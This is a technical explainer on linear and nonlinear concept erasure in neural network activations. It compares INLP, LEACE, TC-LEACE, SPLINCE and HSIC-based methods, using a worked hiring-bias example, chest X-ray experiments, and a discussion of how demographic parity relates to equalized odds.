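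Each round deletes one dimension for a binary attribute and can delete many more for an attribute with many categories. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) applied 20 rounds to BERT to remove 18 part-of-speech categories. This deleted 360 dimensions, whereas their own method deleted 17. After the 20 rounds, a probe could still do better than a constant guess.

The improvements from INLP's extra rounds seem to come from deleting dimensions in general, whether or not they have anything to do with gender, rather than from removing subtler traces of bias. After INLP, GloVe embeddings no longer showed significant associations between gender and careers, and their agreement with human judgements of word similarity improved from 0.373 to 0.489. Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that a single projection along the difference of means did less well on the association tests,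 but that following it with random projections gave results similar to INLP's. Most of INLP's effects also appeared only after linear probes had already stopped working.

### Equal means and linear guardedness

One projection along d can be enough to achieve *linear guardedness*, which means that no linear probe predicts an attribute better than a constant guess under any convex loss, such as the logistic loss used to train probes. Belrose and colleagues proved that, for a binary attribute, this holds if and only if the two groups have equal mean activations.

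If both groups have the same mean activation μ, a linear probe can't achieve a lower average convex loss than a constant guess. The probe gives an activation h the score w·h + b, so its average score is w·μ + b in both groups. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss in each group is at least what it would be if every activation got the score w·μ + b, which is a constant guess.

For the other half, start from the best constant guess, which assigns every CV the probability p, the share of female names in the data. At that point the weights are zero, and the gradient of the logistic loss with respect to them is

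−p(1 − p) d.

If d is not zero, moving the weights slightly along d lowers the loss, so some probe beats the constant guess.

Every linear score therefore has the same average in both groups. If the hiring model's score were a linear function of the edited activations, men and women would have the same average score, but not necessarily the same interview rate. Suppose three women score 1, 1 and −2, and three men score −1, −1 and 2. Both groups average zero, so a probe trained with logistic loss could not reduce its loss by using these scores. But interviewing everyone who scores above zero would select two of the three women and one of the three men. *Null It Out* defines guardedness by accuracy instead of loss. These scores are not guarded by that definition, because classifying people above zero as women and the rest as men would be correct for four of the six.

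Individual pairs can also still differ when the averages are equal. In the scattered set from the previous section, the first pair differed by (2, 6). Projecting out the mean difference, (2, 0), leaves that pair differing by (0, 6).

### LEACE

Many different edits make the means equal. An edit of the form h′ = Ph + b, where P is a matrix, does so exactly when Pd = 0, and this condition says nothing about what P does in other directions. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the edit of this kind with the smallest average squared change to the activations. For a binary attribute, the formula from Belrose and colleagues reduces to

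h′ = h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·d)] d, where w = Σ⁻¹d.

Here μ is the average of all the activations and Σ is their covariance matrix, assumed to be invertible. The vector w points in the same direction as the one used in linear discriminant analysis. LEACE therefore uses the classifier's direction, w, to measure how much to subtract, and subtracts it along the difference of means, d. Ordinary projection uses d for both. LEACE is an *oblique* projection because it moves activations along d, but not onto the plane at right angles to d.

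An example from Belrose and colleagues, recast here as a hiring problem, shows the difference. The first coordinate is 1 for experienced applicants and −1 for inexperienced ones. The second is the sum of experience and gender, with gender counted as 1 for female names and −1 for male names. All four combinations of experience and gender are equally common.

| CV | Activation | After orthogonal projection | After LEACE |
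|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, female name | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Experienced, male name | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Inexperienced, female name | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Inexperienced, male name | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Average squared change | | 2 | 1 |

The group averages are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so d = (0, 2). Orthogonal projection sets the second coordinate to zero. But the two coordinates are correlated, since both contain experience. LEACE accounts for this correlation. Here w = (−2, 2), and the formula subtracts only the part of the second coordinate that the first does not explain.

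Suppose the later layers use the second coordinate as the applicant's score. Before the edit, an experienced man and an inexperienced woman both score 0. Orthogonal projection gives all four applicants a score of 0, which removes both the bias and the model's ability to judge experience. After LEACE, experienced applicants score 1 and inexperienced ones −1, whatever their names. LEACE separates experience from gender this cleanly only because the two are uncorrelated in the example. If they were correlated, LEACE would also remove some of the experience signal.

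LEACE's advantage also depends on the later layers staying unchanged. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves that if two projections remove the same directions, a linear classifier retrained on either result makes identical predictions, provided that training does not penalize large weights. In the hiring example, a retrained classifier could recover experience from the first coordinate, which both methods preserve. Retraining a large language model is often impractical, so the choice of projection matters more there.

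Belrose and colleagues compared LEACE with orthogonal projection by using each to remove part-of-speech information from the input to every block of several language models. LLaMA-7B normally needs 0.69 bits to predict each byte of text. This rose to 1.73 bits with LEACE and 3.24 with orthogonal projection, which is worse than the 2.90 bits needed when predicting from token frequencies alone. Removing random directions made no difference. Some of the gap between the two methods may arise because the orthogonal version also lacked the constant term that keeps the overall average in place.

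An oblique projection can also make activations longer, as when (1, 0) becomes (1, 1) in the table. In early experiments, Belrose and colleagues found layers where activations grew uncontrollably and the model's outputs became undefined. They fixed this by using a weighted average of LEACE and the orthogonal projection. The combined matrix still makes the means equal, because both matrices send d to zero and so any weighted average of them does too.

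### Orthogonal directions are weak evidence

The developer might measure the angle between the gender direction and the experience direction, hoping to predict whether removal is safe. If the directions are at right angles, the two concepts look separate.

The table shows why this is a poor test. The average activation is (1, 1) for experienced applicants and (−1, −1) for inexperienced ones, so the experience direction is only 45° from the gender direction. LEACE still removes gender and keeps experience intact. It can do this because it uses a different *inner product*, the rule for multiplying two vectors that defines lengths and angles. Instead of the ordinary dot product, it uses aᵀΣ⁻¹b, which adjusts for how the activations vary and makes the two directions in the table exactly orthogonal. Holstege and colleagues note that two directions can also be orthogonal under the dot product but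 not after this adjustment, in which case LEACE alters the task signal.

Training does not single out one inner product as correct. Park and colleagues show this for the last step of a language model, which scores each possible next word by the dot product of the final activation and a vector for that word. Doubling one coordinate of every word vector and halving the same coordinate of every final activation leaves the scores and the model's output unchanged, but it changes the angles between word vectors. For example, doubling the first coordinate turns the perpendicular directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) into (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine of 0.6.

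The amount of freedom of this kind varies across the network. According to Yao and colleagues, the vectors that attention blocks compare with one another allow almost any such change, so angles between them are not a property of what the model computes. The same change leaves the residual stream untouched, so this argument does not show the same for angles there. Yao and colleagues accept that a trained model has one particular set of weights, which makes its angles a fact about that model, but say that researchers then have to check other training runs before drawing wider conclusions.

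For a developer editing one model, a better quantity to check is v·d, where v is the vector of weights that later layers use to read a score. If v·d = 0, removing d leaves the score unchanged. This product does not depend on the choice of coordinates, because stretching the activations along an axis shrinks the weights along it by the same factor. In the table, v = (0, 1) and v·d = 2, which correctly indicates that projection will change the score. Yao and colleagues stress that although weights and shifts are both stored as lists of numbers of the same length, they are different kinds of object, and comparing two shifts doesn't reveal what the model reads.

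Park and colleagues instead propose choosing the inner product by meaning. They call two concepts *causally separable* if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Language and gender are separable in this sense, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. Changing English to French and changing English to Russian are not, because one word can't undergo both changes. A *causal inner product* is one under which the directions for any two causally separable concepts are orthogonal. To estimate it, they assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one concept is uninformative about the other. Knowing that a word is French, for example, reveals little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This assumption leaves a family of possible inner products, from which they pick the simplest:

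⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b,

where γ is the output vector of a random word. They acknowledge that they have no principle for preferring this member of the family. In LLaMA-2, most pairs among 27 concepts were nearly orthogonal under it, while related concepts, such as different verb forms, overlapped.

This does not show that a bias is separable from task knowledge. Causal separability depends on which combinations of concepts are possible. Men can be nurses, so gender and nursing are separable in this sense, however strongly a model associates them. The inner product is designed to make separable concepts orthogonal, so finding that they are orthogonal only checks the estimate.

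Chance would also produce near-orthogonality. The cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions is typically about 0.016. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) tested a follow-up to Park and colleagues' work that used the same covariance adjustment. With that adjustment, words for joy were centred near zero on the sadness axis, although one would expect opposites to have negative values. Categories made of random words such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly" looked just as orthogonal, and so did concepts in a model whose word vectors were random and untrained. The overlaps that Park and colleagues found between related concepts suggest that a large inner product is informative, but a value near zero is much less so because arbitrary concepts have it too.

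### New inputs, nonlinear readers and later layers

LEACE and projection along d make the means equal only on the data used to compute them. New CVs will have slightly different averages, and CVs from another country or profession may have very different ones. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) points out that a fully trained logistic probe must perform exactly at chance on the data used to fit LEACE, so chance performance there is not evidence that the erasure worked. Tests on new inputs are more informative, but they should also check within each task label, since gender can be unreadable across all applicants but still readable among the nurses.

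The guarantee also covers only linear probes. Suppose that after the edit, the component along some direction is 1 or −1 for women and 3 or −3 for men. Both groups average zero, so a linear probe detects no difference. If the next layer replaces negative values with zero, as many neural networks do, the difference in spread becomes a difference in means, 0.5 for women and 1.5 for men, which a linear probe can detect.

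A transformer can restore a removed attribute even more simply, by copying it from another token. If the developer edits only the activation at the end of the CV, the activation for the word "Mary" still contains gender, and an attention block in a later layer can copy that information to the end. Editing every token's activation at one layer prevents this copying from that layer, but later blocks may still rebuild the attribute from any nonlinearly encoded information that remains.

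For this reason, Belrose and colleagues erase the attribute at every layer, a procedure they call *concept scrubbing*. Computing all the edits in advance from the unmodified model may not work, because an edit at one layer changes the activations at all the layers after it. They fit LEACE at the first layer, apply it, run the edited activations through the next layer, and fit LEACE again on the result. On the fitting data, this ensures that no linear probe can detect the attribute in the input to any block. The blocks are nonlinear, so they may still be able to use the attribute.

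## Why removal damages the task when bias and task are correlated

The edits described so far make the average activation the same for women and men. When gender is correlated with something the task depends on, part of the difference between those averages is task information, so removing the difference removes that information too.

Suppose a hospital uses the hiring model to find applicants with nursing experience. W is 1 if a CV shows such experience and −1 if it doesn't, and Z is 1 for a female name and −1 for a male one. Half of the applicants are women. 80% of the women and 20% of the men have nursing experience, so W matches Z 80% of the time in both groups. The activation is (2W, Z), which separates the two completely, since the first coordinate records only nursing experience and the second only gender.

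The women's average nursing coordinate is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−2) = 1.2, and the men's is −1.2. The difference of means pooled over all applicants is therefore (2.4, 2), which points more towards nursing than gender. Among applicants with nursing experience, women have the activation (2, 1) and men have (2, −1), a difference of (0, 2). The difference is the same among applicants without nursing experience. Projecting out either direction leaves one number per applicant, the position along the remaining axis.

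| Applicant | Share of CVs | Activation | After removing (2.4, 2) | After removing (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing, female name | 40% | (2, 1) | 0.51 | 2 |
| Nursing, male name | 10% | (2, −1) | 2.05 | 2 |
| No nursing, female name | 10% | (−2, 1) | −2.05 | −2 |
| No nursing, male name | 40% | (−2, −1) | −0.51 | −2 |

Removing the pooled direction shrinks the task gap, the distance between applicants of the same gender with and without nursing experience, from 4 to 2.56. It also leaves a gender gap of 1.54 within each task class, now in favour of men. Women and men both average zero, as linear guardedness requires, but only because a penalty for female names cancels the women's greater experience.

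The damage is worst for the most common applicants. Women with nursing experience and men without it make up 80% of the CVs, and after the edit these two groups are only 1.02 apart. Without noise, a threshold at zero still classifies every CV correctly, but real activations are noisy. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 in each coordinate, the best threshold on the nursing coordinate classifies 98% of CVs correctly before the edit, and the best threshold on what remains classifies 75% correctly after it.

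Removing the within-class direction keeps the task gap at 4 and leaves no gender gap among applicants with the same experience. A probe can still predict gender from the remaining number with 80% accuracy, because most of the nurses are women.

LEACE, which minimises the change to the activations, has the same problem. Here it produces (2W − 1.2Z, 0), which is the number in the fourth column of the table multiplied by a constant. The task gap returns to 4, but the gender gap within each class grows to 2.4, so their ratio is the same as in that column.

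A developer who estimates the gender direction from pairs of CVs that differ only in the name gets (0, 2), because changing "John" to "Mary" does not change anyone's nursing experience. However, after this direction is removed, a linear classifier can still recover some information about gender from the activations across all applicants.

### The covariance has two parts

He and colleagues show that this conflict is general. They code W and Z as 0 or 1 and work with the covariance between the activations h and Z, which for a binary attribute is the pooled difference of means multiplied by a constant. It splits into two parts:

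Cov(h, Z) = [(1 − q) c₀ + q c₁] + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(m₁ − m₀).

Here q is the share of inputs with W = 1. For the two task classes, c₀ and c₁ are the covariances between h and Z, ρ₀ and ρ₁ are the shares of inputs with Z = 1, and m₀ and m₁ are the average activations. The part in square brackets measures how the activations vary with gender among people with the same experience. The rest comes from W, because the classes differ in both their average activations and their proportions of women.

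In the hiring example, the two parts are

(0.6, 0.5) = (0, 0.32) + (0.6, 0.18).

All of the nursing coordinate's covariance with gender runs through W. An eraser that uses only Z is computed from the total covariance, (0.6, 0.5), so it cannot separate the part that runs through W from the rest.

Overall linear guardedness means that the left side is zero after the edit, so the two parts on the right must cancel. If W and Z are associated and the task classes still have different average activations, the part that runs through W is not zero. The within-class part must then be equal and opposite, which appears in the table as the reversed gender gap.

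He and colleagues' Proposition 1 states the same conflict for a score. Let π₁ be the share of women with W = 1 and π₀ the share of men, so that the association is β = π₁ − π₀. If β is not zero and the activations are linearly guarded overall, no linear score can have both of these properties:

- Within each task class, its average is the same for women and men.
- Its average differs between the task classes.

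To prove it, suppose a score averages g₁ for everyone with W = 1 and g₀ for everyone with W = 0, whatever their gender. A share π₁ of the women have W = 1, so the women's average is g₀ + π₁(g₁ − g₀). The men's average is g₀ + π₀(g₁ − g₀). The difference is

(π₁ − π₀)(g₁ − g₀) = β(g₁ − g₀).

Linear guardedness requires every linear score to have the same average in both groups, so this difference must be zero. Since β is not zero, g₁ must equal g₀, so the score now has the same average in both task classes.

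In the hiring example, if a score averages 2 for nurses and −2 for everyone else, the averages for women and men differ by 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. Choosing another direction or inner product, or estimating the gender direction more accurately, doesn't change this difference. The size of the conflict depends on how strongly gender and occupation are associated in the data and how strongly the activations encode occupation, even when, as here, the model stores the two in separate coordinates.

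Stronger erasure does not help. Even if the edited activations are completely independent of Z, so that no classifier of any kind can predict gender from them, the same argument applies to nonlinear scores. Any score that carries information about W must also carry information about gender among people with the same W. He et al. note that fair-classification researchers already knew this version of the result.

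When the bias and the task are not associated, the two goals are compatible, but reaching one does not guarantee reaching the other. For example, let W and Z be independent coin flips, and let the activation be 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. The activation alone does not help predict Z, since it is 1 half the time for each value of Z, but together with W it determines Z exactly. In the linear counterpart, gender shifts the activations one way among nurses and equally far the opposite way among everyone else. If the two classes are the same size and each is half women, the pooled difference of means is zero, so LEACE removes nothing.

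### What complete independence costs in errors

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a lower bound on the error that results from making activations independent of an attribute. Any classifier that uses such activations must give positive predictions to both groups at the same rate, a condition known as *demographic parity*. The two groups' error rates then add up to at least |β|, the difference between the groups' rates of positive labels, so at least one group has an error rate of |β|/2 or more.

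Suppose 80% of the women and 20% of the men have nursing experience, and the classifier labels a share t of the women as having it. It then misclassifies at least |0.8 − t| of the women. Parity requires the same share t for the men, so it also misclassifies at least |t − 0.2| of them. These two error rates add up to at least 0.6 for any t, so one group has an error rate of at least 30%, even though the original activations contained enough information to classify everyone correctly. If the classifier only comes close to parity, the minimum sum of 0.6 falls by the remaining difference between the groups' positive rates.

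This bound does not apply to linear guardedness, which allows the groups to have different rates of positive predictions. In the hiring example, a threshold at zero still picks out exactly the nurses after the pooled direction is removed.

The minimum also doesn't measure how much error is added by moving towards parity. Zhao and Gordon trained networks on 1994 US census data to predict whether someone earned at least $50,000, which was true of 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women. With exact parity, the error rates for the two groups must therefore add up to at least 0.197, but the ordinary network's already added up to 0.275. They then trained the network to stop a second network from predicting gender from its activations. At a moderate setting, the gap between the shares of men and women predicted to earn at least $50,000 fell from 0.189 to 0.032, while the summed error rose only to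 0.295. At the strongest setting, the gap fell only slightly further, to 0.028, but the summed error rose to 0.360.

### Removing the attribute within each task class

He and colleagues built an eraser, *task-conditional LEACE* or TC-LEACE, that preserves the part of the covariance explained by W. It removes the within-class covariances c₀ and c₁ by erasing at most two directions, and otherwise works like LEACE. On the fitting data, women and men then have the same average activation within each task class. Fitting TC-LEACE requires examples labeled with both W and Z, but a developer can then apply a single formula to new inputs without knowing either label. The developer has to choose the task before fitting, because a different W gives different within-class directions.

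They tested it on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The task was to detect a pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. The attribute was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to drain the air, so it reveals how the patient was treated. A pneumothorax appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without, which gives β ≈ 0.77. In the scenario, the hospital wants to hide which images contain tubes before it shares activations from RAD-DINO, an image model trained on chest X-rays, so that others can train pneumothorax detectors.

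The results use *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. He and colleagues trained attackers to detect the tube from the edited activations, using logistic regression or a small neural network, whichever did better on validation data. *Conditional leakage* is how well an attacker can still detect the tube when the diagnosis is known, measured among images with the same diagnosis.

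| AUROC | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, all images | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |

LEACE lowered the linear probe's accuracy by 0.176, and TC-LEACE lowered it by 0.042. Among images with the same diagnosis, the two methods hid the tube to about the same degree. The only benefit of LEACE's larger accuracy loss was that the tube became harder to predict across the whole set of images, where the diagnosis is itself a strong clue to whether a tube is present.

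As the hiring example suggests, most of the loss, about 73%, came from comparisons between an image with a tube and an image without one. The linear probe's AUROC for distinguishing treated pneumothoraces from images with neither a tube nor a pneumothorax dropped from 0.949 to 0.614. For untreated pneumothoraces, it dropped from 0.886 to 0.808. LEACE had lowered the scores of images with tubes to compensate for how many of them show the disease.

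TC-LEACE also did better than LEACE when no image in the comparison had a tube, scoring 0.854 against 0.808. So even if its probe kept using tubes as a shortcut for the diagnosis, that explains at most some of its advantage.

The neural network's task performance fell very little under either eraser, since LEACE limits only what linear classifiers can extract. This helps recipients who can train a new nonlinear classifier on the edited activations, but a developer who edits a language model without retraining its later layers may not get the same benefit.

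The experiment also shows that an audit based on AUROC across all images can mislead. After LEACE, an attacker who saw only the activations could still predict which images showed a tube among those with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771. Across all images the attacker reached 0.804, which is below the 0.886 (0.5 + β/2) achievable from the diagnosis alone, so an auditor might wrongly conclude that the activations reveal nothing beyond the diagnosis. The same audit would rate TC-LEACE as leakier than LEACE, although the two leak almost equally among images with the same diagnosis.

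The main weakness is the small number of patients with a tube but no pneumothorax. Each test set contained only 34 such images, and TC-LEACE estimated a direction in 768 dimensions from about 100 of them. Among patients without a pneumothorax, a linear attacker did slightly better after TC-LEACE than after LEACE. He and colleagues checked whether this was estimation error by fitting both erasers to the same activations the hospital would release. Linear attackers who knew the diagnosis then reached 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnostic classes after LEACE, but only 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. With two other image models, TC-LEACE again avoided about three quarters of the linear loss, but conditional leakage was 0.025 and 0.023 higher than under LEACE. Both increases were detectable but within the 0.0785 margin the researchers had set in advance.

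### Weaker associations

A β of 0.77 is unusually high. He and colleagues ran a broader test on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs labelled for 40 attributes. They analysed 85 pairs of attributes with four image models, using one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as the one to hide. Smiling and high cheekbones had the strongest association, at 0.684, but most associations were weak. Even in the top third, the average |β| was only 0.226.

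LEACE did correspondingly little damage. Across all pairs, it lowered the linear probe's AUROC on comparisons between the two attribute groups by 0.011 to 0.014, depending on the image model. TC-LEACE reduced this loss to between 0.004 and 0.007. After the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested, as they had committed to doing, TC-LEACE's advantage was no longer statistically significant for any of the four models (p = 0.056 to 0.109).

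TC-LEACE helped mainly in the third of pairs with the strongest associations, where it removed about two thirds of this loss. It made almost no difference in the middle third and was very slightly worse than LEACE in the weakest third, probably because it can remove two directions where LEACE removes one. These breakdowns were descriptive and not part of the planned test, but they agree with the theory, which predicts that the benefit disappears as β approaches zero.

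A developer can estimate the damage before editing anything. Suppose the scores are bell-shaped with the same spread in all four combinations of W and Z, and the task classes are equally far apart in both attribute groups. Overall guardedness then multiplies the distance between task classes by 1 − β for pairs that follow the association and by 1 + β for pairs that go against it. In the hiring example, the same-gender task gap is 2.56 after the edit. The gap between a woman with nursing experience and a man without it is 0.4 times that, or 1.02, and the gap between a man with it and a woman without it is 1.6 times that, or 4.10. The pairs whose gap shrinks make up 64% of all pairs of a nurse and a non-nurse, while the pairs that go against the association make up 4%.

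He and colleagues used a more general version of this formula, which lets the distance between task classes differ by group, to predict from unedited activations how much LEACE would reduce task performance. On CelebA, the prediction accounted for 92% to 96% of the variation between pairs. On the chest X-rays, it predicted a loss of 0.146 from comparisons between tube groups. This was higher than the actual 0.128 because the averages that LEACE equalises on its fitting data are not exactly equal for new patients.

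### Protecting the task signal

Another approach is to keep the overall target but forbid the edit from weakening the task. Holstege and colleagues do this with a method called SPLINCE. It finds the smallest change to the activations that meets two conditions:

Cov(h′, Z) = 0 and Cov(h′, W) = Cov(h, W).

SPLINCE edits activations so that they have no covariance with the attribute but keep their original covariance with the task label. This is possible unless the two original covariances point along the same line, because then any edit that removes one also removes the other. Holstege and colleagues report that SPLINCE preserved more task information than other erasers on Bias in Bios, where a model predicts people's occupations from short biographies, and on Winobias, which tests whether models match pronouns to occupations by stereotype.

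But SPLINCE meets the condition that causes the conflict. It keeps the task classes apart on average while making the overall covariance with Z zero. By the covariance split, the groups must therefore differ within at least one class when W and Z are associated.

In the hiring example, SPLINCE restores the average nursing coordinate to 2 for applicants with nursing experience and −2 for the rest. Among those with experience, women get 1.25 and men get 5, which averages to 2 because there are four times as many women. The gender gap among equally experienced applicants is now 3.75, compared with 1.54 after ordinary projection and 2.4 after LEACE. All three edits leave the same mixture of nursing and gender, 2W − 1.2Z, and differ only in how much they scale it.

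Retraining a linear classifier can undo this stretching, so SPLINCE then gains little or nothing over LEACE. On the chest X-rays, He and colleagues found differences of at most 0.009 between the two. SPLINCE helps when later layers stay fixed and are tuned to a task signal of the usual strength, but those layers would also receive the enlarged gender gap.

Another approach is to transform the activations before erasing anything. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measure how much erasing one concept with LEACE reduces a probe's ability to predict another, as a share of its original ability. In the hiring example, erasing gender removes 36% of the variance in W that a linear probe could explain. Pont and Garth then train a transformation that reduces this interference, and apply existing erasers to the result. This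 raised accuracy by an average of 21.9 percentage points on the combination of task label and attribute where accuracy was lowest, with about the same amount of the attribute still readable. Improvements of this size suggest that ordinary erasers often do more damage than necessary. Proposition 1 still holds for the edited activations, whatever transformation came before.

### Probes that pick up task features

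So far, the pooled difference contained task information because the averages differed along it. A trained probe can pick up task features even when it doesn't need them. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) consider activations that hold the task and the attribute in separate coordinates, where the attribute's coordinates alone predict it perfectly. They prove that a probe trained to leave the widest possible gap between the groups will still put weight on the task coordinates if those coordinates separate the examples closest to the boundary.

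To see why, change the hiring example slightly, so that the gender coordinate is more extreme for applicants who go against the association. The activations are now:

- (2, 1) for women with nursing experience
- (−2, −1) for men without it
- (−2, 3) for women without it
- (2, −3) for men with it

The gender coordinate alone classifies every applicant correctly, with the closest applicants at a distance of 1 from the boundary. These are women with nursing experience and men without it, so tilting the probe towards nursing moves them further away. The direction (1, 2) gives the widest gap, with every applicant at a distance of 1.79. This probe is no more accurate than one that uses gender alone, but a third of its total weight is on nursing.

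Projecting out (1, 2) can turn a fair model into an unfair one. If the later layers score applicants by the nursing coordinate alone, everyone with nursing experience scores 2 before the edit, but afterwards the women score 1.2 and the men 2.8. Further rounds of iterative nullspace projection cannot repair this, because information about gender and nursing is now mixed and each round deletes more of both.

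Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers that did not rely on the attribute, because they had been trained only on examples that shared one value of it. An ideal eraser would leave such a classifier unchanged. One classifier, based on the language model RoBERTa, judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the attribute was the presence of negation words such as "never". When negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for erasure, iterative projection eventually reduced the classifier to random guessing at every level of correlation they tried. Two classifiers of tweets, with the author's gender or race as the attribute, fell below 60% accuracy. In a synthetic task, accuracy collapsed sooner when the correlation was stronger.

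Stopping erasure early did not solve the problem. In the synthetic task, the classifier had to detect number words, and the attribute to be erased was sentence length. When the task and attribute labels matched 80% of the time, accuracy first dropped at the 27th recorded step. If erasure had stopped there, changing the sentence length would have changed the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before any erasure.

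These results also weaken the case for amnesic probing, because removing the attribute lowered performance even though the classifiers had never used it. Amnesic probing's random-direction control does not rule out this problem, because random directions do not align with the task as a probe's direction does. The proof covers probes that maximise the gap, which logistic probes approach on separable data if trained long enough, so it does not apply directly to a difference of means. Kumar and colleagues' check does apply there, because a developer can take a classifier known not to use the attribute, apply any eraser, and see whether the classifier's decisions change.

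### Should removal cover everyone, or only people with the same task label?

The mathematics doesn't determine which of the two targets is right. He and colleagues relate them to two fairness criteria. They relate overall guardedness to demographic parity, which requires equal rates of positive decisions across groups, and within-class guardedness to *equalized odds*. A classifier satisfies equalized odds if women and men with nursing experience have the same chance of an interview, and so do women and men without it. The correspondence is loose because linear guardedness concerns average scores, while these criteria concern decisions.

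*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) introduced equalized odds as an alternative to parity. Hardt, Price and Srebro object that an employer could satisfy parity by choosing qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other at the same rate. Parity also rules out a perfect classifier whenever the groups differ in how often W = 1. If the hospital needs nurses and the CVs record nursing experience accurately, it seems hard to call it discrimination to interview exactly the people who have that experience. Within-class removal allows the hospital to do this.

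One argument for the overall target is that W may itself be biased. Suppose the label records whether earlier managers hired the applicant, rather than whether the applicant has nursing experience. If those managers preferred women for nursing jobs, the association between W and Z includes that preference. Within-class removal then preserves it, and under Zhao and Gordon's bound every departure from the managers' decisions is an error. Regulators also look at overall rates. Under the "80% rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, as *Ethical Adversaries* (2020) describes it, a selection process may have a disparate impact if one group's selection rate is no more than 80% of another's. A hospital that interviewed only the applicants with nursing experience would select men at 25% of the rate for women.

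A developer cannot settle this with data on the attribute, the label and the model's decisions alone. Hardt and colleagues prove that two situations can produce identical data even though the attribute influences the outcome in different ways, one of which may seem fair and the other unfair. Agreeing on equal opportunity as the principle doesn't help either, because *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) derives both parity and equalized odds from it as special cases. The developer has to decide whether to trust the label, which requires knowing where it came from.

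In privacy, the argument for within-class removal is that the hospital has already agreed to let recipients learn the diagnosis. The diagnosis alone predicts a tube with an AUROC of 0.886, so hiding the same inference in the activations damages the permitted task without protecting anyone from a recipient who has the diagnoses. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the hospital can still hide who has a tube.

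A patient may reasonably care whether strangers can infer their treatment, however they do it. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (2024) makes the similar point that activations revealing nothing beyond the task can still lead to harm because of what the task itself reveals. Overall removal also gave some protection in the X-ray experiment, where attackers who had only the activations reached 0.804 after LEACE and 0.857 after TC-LEACE. If the hospital shares activations without diagnoses and the inference would be damaging, it may prefer the lower number and accept a worse pneumothorax detector. If even 0.804 is too high, it should restrict who gets the activations, because neither eraser can bring that number down to chance.

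## What survives linear removal and what it costs to remove the rest

Linear erasure leaves part of an attribute in the activations, as the attackers in the X-ray experiment showed. In *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), Gonen and Goldberg gave an early demonstration using the word embeddings that Bolukbasi and colleagues had debiased. They took the 500 words that leaned most towards "he" in the original embedding and the 500 that leaned most towards "she", then clustered their debiased vectors into two groups without using gender labels. The groups matched the original leanings for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. A support vector machine trained on 1,000 debiased words predicted the original leanings of 4,000 others with about 89% accuracy, down from 98%. "Nurse" no longer leaned towards "she", but it was still close to words such as "receptionist" and "caregiver", because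 debiasing had moved them all in the same direction.

A second method trained an embedding to confine gender to one coordinate and then dropped that coordinate. Clustering still recovered the gender leanings of 85.6% of the words, and the classifier recovered 96.5%.

The information that survived in these results may have been linear. The clustering algorithm, k-means, divides two groups with a flat boundary, so a linear classifier could have made the same split. Bolukbasi and colleagues had removed a single direction, which left male-leaning and female-leaning words with different averages. LEACE makes those averages equal, so whatever an attacker finds after it comes from other differences between the groups.

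### Equal averages, different shapes

Suppose that after LEACE, the activation's component along some axis is within 0.5 of zero for every CV with a female name. For male names it is −2 or 2, equally often. Both groups average zero, so gender is linearly guarded along this axis. But a rule that labels a CV male if its component is more than 1 from zero, and female otherwise, is always right.

Equalising the spread as well would not be enough. If the women's components are −1 or 1 equally often, and the men's are 0 half the time and otherwise −1.41 or 1.41 equally often, both groups have mean 0 and variance 1, but the groups can still be told apart by their distance from zero.

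Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, measured how much gender information survives linear removal, using biographies from 28 professions in the Bias in Bios dataset. They applied LEACE to activations from 13 language models, then removed the two directions along which the women's and men's covariances differed most. On average, a small neural network still predicted gender 14.8 percentage points better than always guessing "male", which is right about 54% of the time.

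### Making two groups indistinguishable

To stop every possible attacker, an eraser has to give both groups the same distribution of activations. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, pursue this with a measure called the *Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion*, or HSIC. A linear eraser checks whether the activation has any covariance with gender. HSIC also checks many smooth functions of the activation, and adds up the squared covariances. In the first example above, the component has no covariance with gender but its square does. For n inputs, the estimate is

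HSIC = (1/n²) tr(KHLH),

where K holds the similarity of every pair of activations, L the similarity of every pair of attribute values, and H subtracts averages. The result is large when inputs from the same group resemble each other more than inputs from different groups. With a suitable measure of similarity, such as a Gaussian function of distance, its true value is zero only if the activations and the attribute are independent.

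Their method, Obliviator, repeats two steps:

1. It trains a small neural network to transform the activations. The loss rewards low HSIC with gender, and high HSIC with the original activations and with the previous round's output. If task labels are available, it also rewards high HSIC with those.
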